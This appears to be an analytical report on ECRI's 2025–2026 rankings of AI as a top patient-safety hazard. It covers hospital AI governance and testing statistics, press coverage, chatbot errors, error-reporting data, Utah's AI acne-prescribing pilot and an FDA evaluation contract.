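Patients and families are often the first to notice that something has gone wrong, but they can't see most clinical AI, as Joyce and colleagues point out. Some health systems now send every safety report that might involve AI to a specialist. Joyce and colleagues also suggest adding a thumbs-down button to the software so that clinicians can quickly report strange outputs.

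### The March 2025 patient safety report

ECRI raised governance again three months after the hazards list, in its Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns for 2025, which covers all of patient care, not only technology. "Insufficient governance of artificial intelligence" ranked second, behind the dismissal of concerns raised by patients, families and caregivers. Radiology Business' *'Insufficient governance of AI' is the No. 2 patient safety threat* attributes the ranking partly to a 2023 survey in which only about 16% of hospital executives said they had a systemwide policy on AI use and data access.

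Much of the advice, including the committee, the training and the incident reports, repeats the hazards report. Digital Health Insights' *AI governance shortfalls among top patient safety risks for 2025* lists some additions. Staff should know whom to tell about AI concerns and which events to report. Hospitals should tell patients when AI affects their care, especially when generative AI helps with documentation or communication. Patient representatives should help write these explanations. ECRI also wants hospitals to obtain patients' consent, and its 2026 advice on diagnosis adds a chance to opt out, according to AHA's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026).

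Consent is the most debatable of these. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (2026), the legal scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen note that doctors don't ask permission for each device they use, and wonder whether every radiology report would need a disclaimer. A hospital with dozens of AI tools could give patients so many notices that nobody reads them. Telling patients about an AI scribe that records their conversation seems much easier to justify than telling them about software that sorts a radiologist's queue.

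### The Joint Commission's version

ECRI can only advise hospitals, but the Joint Commission, their main accreditor in the US, has more power over them. In 2025 it published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry.

ECRI's advice largely agrees with the guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI. Both include formal governance, questions for vendors, tests on local data, monitoring, training and incident reports. The Joint Commission and CHAI devote two of their seven elements to privacy and data security, which ECRI's public list mentions only briefly. Their guidance is also more flexible. A hospital may use its existing quality and safety committees, check administrative tools less often than clinical ones, and let vendors supply some of the monitoring, whereas ECRI prefers independent testers.

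ECRI is stricter than the Joint Commission and CHAI on one important point, recording a baseline. Both tell hospitals to assess relevant outcomes, but their guidance has no baseline step, so a hospital could follow all of it and still not know whether its AI was better than what it had before. Angus and colleagues complain that most standards for responsible AI deal with safety monitoring or following procedures rather than whether a tool improves outcomes.

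Neither set of advice was compulsory when Palmieri and colleagues published their article online in December 2025, because the Joint Commission had not made its guidance a condition of accreditation. They still expect the advice to matter in court, since judges may look to guidance from reputable organizations when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care.

### How many hospitals test their AI

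A January 2025 study in Health Affairs, based on a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models connected to their health records. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

These widely quoted figures understate how common testing is. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, published by ONC, the federal health IT office, uses the same survey and reports that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI models tested at least a few for accuracy and 73% for bias. The shares that tested all or most of their models were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, so the Health Affairs study probably counted only those hospitals. By 2024 these shares had risen to 71% and 57%.

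Almost all of that progress was in hospitals that belong to larger systems. The table shows the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their predictive models.

| | Independent, 2023 | Independent, 2024 | In a system, 2023 | In a system, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 44% | 41% | 66% | 76% |
| Tested for bias | 30% | 31% | 46% | 62% |
| Monitored after installation | not asked | 38% | not asked | 62% |

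Hospitals reported these figures themselves and may have overstated them. The survey also did not define how thorough a test had to be. Its wording allowed a hospital to count tests on data from anywhere in its health system, which may explain part of the gap. But access to such data is a real advantage, as the 80-case example shows.

The figures also cover only predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the 2024 share. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were less likely than others to use predictive AI but about equally likely to use generative AI. Scribes and chatbots are therefore reaching hospitals with little capacity to check them.

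Money is part of the problem. In a Black Book Research survey of 182 hospital leaders, reported by Advisory Board (2025), small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance in 2026. Large systems planned to spend 6.8%, and their budgets are presumably much bigger.

Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work. State agencies license doctors, so a hospital doesn't have to examine each new one from scratch, but no such agency exists for AI. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories that would vet AI tools for everyone. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and critics fear that a group with so many industry members would favor the dominant vendors. ECRI already evaluates AI tools for its members, so its advice to seek outside validation also benefits its own business.

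Central testing would still be a large improvement for small hospitals, especially for detecting bias. But hospitals would also need local checks, because Michigan and Emory needed very different alert settings for the same sepsis model.

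## How the press reported the ranking, and what ECRI found and did in 2025 and 2026

The trade press reported ECRI's 2025 ranking quickly and mostly accurately, but didn't ask anyone outside ECRI for their opinion of it. Since then ECRI has put AI first on two more lists, tested chatbots, opened its reporting network to AI errors and received a contract from FDA. It still has no figures on how often AI harms patients.

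### The coverage of December 2024

Reporters could use a news release, the free brief and a public webcast. Healthcare Dive published the most useful article for hospitals that wanted to act. Miliard, in Healthcare IT News, gave the fullest explanation of what the ranking meant. MedTech Dive and Wicklund, in HealthLeaders, mostly repeated the brief. The Association of Health Care Journalists recommended the list to its members as a source of story ideas.

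| Article | How ECRI chooses the hazards | What hospitals should do about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare Dive | Nothing | Governance, staff training, outside validation, monitoring, disclosure by vendors |
| Miliard | The list reflects ECRI's judgment about priorities, not a count of reports or injuries | Evaluate and deploy it properly, without details |
| MedTech Dive | Nothing | Take precautions, without details |
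| Wicklund | Nothing | Monitor it continuously |
| Association of Health Care Journalists | Names four sources, including member surveys | One sentence quoted from the brief |

ECRI said that AI poses significant risks if hospitals don't assess and manage it properly. Headlines generally left out that condition, including ECRI's own, "Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list". Healthcare IT News called AI "a new risk" at the top of the list, which a hurried reader could take to mean that ECRI had never listed it before, though Miliard notes in the article that it was fifth the previous year. The Association of Health Care Journalists came closest to ECRI's meaning, because it named the use of AI "without proper oversight" as the hazard in its first sentence.

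The word "top" creates a bigger risk of misunderstanding, because most people would take the top hazard to be the technology that injures the most patients. Of these five articles, only Miliard's corrects that impression.

None of the five articles quotes a hospital, an AI vendor or an independent researcher, so they contain no dissent. That is weak evidence that everyone agreed, because the articles came out within days of the list and no company had a reason to reply to a warning that named no product. But an obvious question was why ECRI had ranked AI above anesthesia alarm settings that had already contributed to deaths.

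### Why the same hazards return

Soon after the list came out, Schabacker asked in *Déjà Vu in Healthcare Tech Hazards* why ECRI had to keep listing the same hazards. AI had been on four of the last five lists, home-use devices on five of the last six, and cybersecurity on eight in a row. He blamed an industry that treats new technology as a cure-all and then deals with each problem in isolation. He recommended ECRI's "Total Systems Safety" approach, which considers equipment, people, tasks and workplace culture together instead of reacting to one accident at a time.

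He may be right about the industry, but a simpler explanation for the repetition is that "AI" and "cybersecurity" are such broad categories that a different problem can put them back on the list each year. Schabacker also gave no evidence that hospitals using ECRI's approach have fewer accidents. His remedy includes a "just culture", in which staff feel safe reporting mistakes, and ECRI bought The Just Culture Company in 2024.

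In a 2025 interview with Chief Healthcare Executive, *Why AI remains a top concern for patient safety*, he said that tools sold as decision support "very quickly become decision-making" because doctors who are short of time will rely on anything that seems reasonable. If he is right, heavy workloads help cause overreliance, and training alone won't prevent it.

Schabacker singled out larger providers for poor governance, but in the federal survey data, hospitals in larger systems were much more likely than independent ones to test their predictive models. Larger systems may still have more ungoverned AI in total because they use more AI.

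### The chatbot tests of January 2026

In January 2026 ECRI put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its hazards list for 2026. This entry is much narrower than the 2025 one, which covered every AI tool in a hospital, but it also extends beyond hospitals because patients use chatbots at home. OpenAI reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information.

The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency for patient safety, reports in *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* that ECRI deliberately tested only general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. ECRI left out tools designed for health, including ChatGPT Health and Open Evidence, a service for physicians that draws on medical journals. The results therefore apply to the chatbots doctors may use on their phones, but not to those a hospital is most likely to choose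 for them.

ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* reports that ECRI asked a chatbot whether the return electrode used in electrosurgery could go over the shoulder blade, and the chatbot wrongly said yes. In electrosurgery, a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with an electric current, which leaves the body through the return electrode, a large pad on the patient's skin. Over a bony area, the pad may not make even contact, and the current can then concentrate in one spot and burn the skin. ECRI also says chatbots have suggested incorrect diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests, promoted poor-quality supplies and invented body parts.

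The electrode example is useful because a technician who asks a chatbot where to place an electrode doesn't seem to be asking for medical advice. A governance committee that thinks only about diagnosis would overlook that question. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* warns that even questions about how to use a device or which supplies to buy can affect patients' safety.

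The examples prove that such errors occur but not how often. ECRI's release and brief don't give the number of questions it asked or the share of answers that were wrong, and they don't name the chatbot that approved the electrode. Developers also update these models frequently, so the same question might get a correct answer now. (It might not, either. Omar's team found GPT-5 no less biased than its predecessor.)

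ECRI advises people to learn the chatbots' limits and check important answers with a knowledgeable source. It wants health systems to set up AI governance committees, train clinicians and audit the tools. Most of this is second-best by ECRI's own standards, because it writes in the same brief that eliminating a hazard through engineering is always preferable to training that can only warn of it.

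The advice to check with a professional is also hardest to follow for the people who most need it. ECRI expects rising costs and the closure of hospitals and clinics to lead more patients to use chatbots instead of a doctor. For these patients, a chatbot should be compared with a web search or no advice at all. ECRI tells hospitals to ask whether an AI tool works better than what it replaces, but it doesn't ask this about chatbots in its public material.

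The press handled this list much as it had the previous one. Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* follows the press release closely, often word for word, and quotes only ECRI. In *ECRI's Top 10 Tech Hazards of 2026*, Wicklund (2026) wrote that AI's ranking came "as expected".

### AI in diagnosis, March 2026

Two months later, AI also ranked first on ECRI's other annual list, the Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns, in an entry titled "Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma". AI-related entries on that list had ranked fourth in 2024 and second in 2025. ECRI produces the list with its affiliate, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, and draws on the views of senior healthcare executives.

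The dilemma is that AI can improve diagnosis by retrieving data and reducing some of doctors' biases, but doctors who trust it too much may make the errors it was supposed to prevent. Most of the causes ECRI lists, such as biased data, hallucination and brittleness, were already in the 2025 hazards report. Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI's Patient Safety Challenge List* (2026) describes another, the loss of skills. ECRI cites research that overreliance on AI can erode critical thinking, and reports a concern that experienced clinicians will lose diagnostic skills and trainees may never acquire them.

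ECRI's whole approach depends on clinicians catching the AI's mistakes. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans without AI may notice errors that one who has always used it might miss.

AHA lists all 14 of ECRI's recommendations. Many repeat its earlier advice on governance, training and reporting. Others are new or more specific:

- Assess how a tool will fit into clinicians' work, and ask staff how satisfied they are with it.
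- Record when AI was used and how it affected the diagnosis.
- Tell clinicians to seek second opinions on diagnoses generated by AI.
- Test clinicians' diagnostic skills regularly and teach them about cognitive biases.

Keeping a record of AI use is probably the most valuable of these. If a hospital discovers a missed cancer a year later, investigators can look up whether AI was involved instead of relying on a doctor's memory. Ideally, the software would create the record automatically, because busy doctors will forget.

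According to Healthcare Innovation, ECRI wants patient consent for using generative AI in diagnosis and for uploading patients' information to an AI system. That limit partly answers the objection that every radiology report would need a disclaimer, since much image-reading software is not generative.

### Counting AI errors

On 25 August 2026, ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover AI explicitly. Healthcare staff can now report a suspected AI error, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI investigates each report, tells the person who reported it what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it finds a wider danger.

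ECRI said it made the change because healthcare has no central system for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. Economou of Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* that there is still no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event.

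ECRI's own figures come from its webcast poll and a 2026 survey. In the poll, 7% of attendees knew of a possible AI-related incident. The survey covered the past year and had 124 respondents, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance.

| Answer in the 2026 survey | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Met an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading | 31% | 38 |
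| Had not met one | 34% | 42 |
| Unsure | 35% | 43 |
| Reported that an AI error reached a patient or affected a care decision | 9% | 11 |

The "unsure" group may be the most informative, because safety leaders who can't say whether they have seen a wrong output probably work in hospitals that don't check outputs systematically. Even if everyone else answered correctly, the true share of respondents who had seen a wrong output could be anywhere from 31% to 66%, depending on what the unsure respondents had seen.

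ECRI's 7% and 9% are percentages of people, not rates of harm. A rate of harm would be the number of harmful errors divided by the number of times staff used AI. For example, one hospital might use an AI scribe for 100,000 visits a year and another for 500. If one error reached a patient at each, leaders at both hospitals would answer yes, although the second hospital's error rate would be 200 times higher.

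The questions also covered more than actual harm. The webcast question included incidents that only had the potential to cause harm, and an error in the survey could have affected a decision without injuring anyone. The survey figure is also hard to generalize from because it rests on only 11 people. Even if the 124 respondents were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, and ECRI's announcement doesn't explain how it recruited them.

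The figures could be too high if people who had seen a problem were more willing to answer, or too low if staff had missed AI's part in some incidents. The difference between 7% and 9% also does not show that errors are increasing, because ECRI asked different people different questions.

AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* also simplifies slightly, describing all 124 respondents as quality, safety, risk and compliance leaders. ECRI wrote that they were "mostly" such leaders.

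The expanded network won't produce a rate either, because reporting is voluntary and ECRI won't know how often people used each tool. ECRI can still find patterns in the reports. If four hospitals report that the same AI scribe turns "no allergy to penicillin" into "allergy to penicillin", it can warn other hospitals. To help staff who don't know what to report, ECRI has published a short guide, which also explains how to tell whether a device uses AI.

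### Utah's AI prescriptions

In 2024 ECRI accepted AI on the condition that human decision-making stay at the core of care. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that gradually removes doctors from individual decisions. In the pilot, Nolla Health, a New York company, uses AI to issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire, scan their faces and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI handles only drugs applied to the skin, and clinicians handle anything else.

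ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes how physician oversight declines in stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 more patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. Later, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move from one stage to the next, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state.

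Doctors clearly make the decisions at the start, provided they review the prescriptions carefully. By the end, doctors will never see nine out of ten of the prescriptions without a reported problem, so they will no longer be making the decisions, and on a plain reading the arrangement will not meet ECRI's condition.

There is still a reasonable case for the pilot. Acne is rarely dangerous, patients can message a physician at any time, and state officials point to long waits and a shortage of health workers. Under ECRI's own way of rating risk, the pilot's risk is lower because acne is not a serious condition, but higher because the AI chooses the treatment, which is the largest role it could have.

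The safety targets are weaker than they sound. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and two doctors will have approved all of those prescriptions. Physicians may also agree with the AI partly because they rely on it too much, since they are reviewing prescriptions it has already written. The 10% sample will often miss rare mistakes. If five of 1,000 prescriptions in a month are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 59% chance of including none of the five. The company has some additional evidence from more than 10,000 cases that it says it tested beforehand.

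The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) keeps the company answerable for mistakes by forbidding it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. The agreement lasts 12 months and does not endorse the technology.

Utah's doctors had objected strongly to an earlier pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board sent a letter urging officials to suspend that pilot, according to *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, an article by the law firm Hooper Lundy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. KSL reported that the state included board members in developing the acne pilot.

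### The FDA contract, November 2026

On 18 November 2026, at a conference in Las Vegas, Schabacker announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI-enabled devices in real use. ECRI was looking for US hospitals to take part. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that the details came from his remarks and that he gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. ECRI had already answered an FDA request for comments on the subject in December 2025.

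If hospitals record every use of a device as well as its errors, this work could give ECRI an error rate, which the surveys and incident reports lack, and show whether it rises over time. But the contract covers only medical devices, so it generally excludes scribes, the AI tools that respondents to ECRI's survey encountered most often (37%).

Most of Schabacker's questions for buyers matched ECRI's earlier advice, though he also suggested asking who else uses the device and whether those hospitals have similar patients. His question "Who has the authority?" was more distinctive. Before a hospital starts using a tool, it should decide who can override it, who can shut it off for a whole unit, and who decides that it is safe to turn back on. Otherwise, a nurse who notices a device malfunctioning at 3 a.m. may not know whether she is allowed to turn it off.

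He also doubted that nominal human review offers much protection. A hospital can require a doctor to look at every X-ray that AI has interpreted, but a quick glance is no evidence that the doctor would catch a serious error. The hospital has to specify what the doctor should check and audit whether the check works. It could test this in a training exercise by giving doctors old X-rays with some deliberately wrong AI readings and counting how many of the errors they catch.

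This improves on ECRI's 2024 position, because a hospital can find out whether human review works as a safeguard by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

As of 5 December 2026, ECRI had not published its 2027 hazards list. The list was not overdue, since the 2026 list came out in January 2026.
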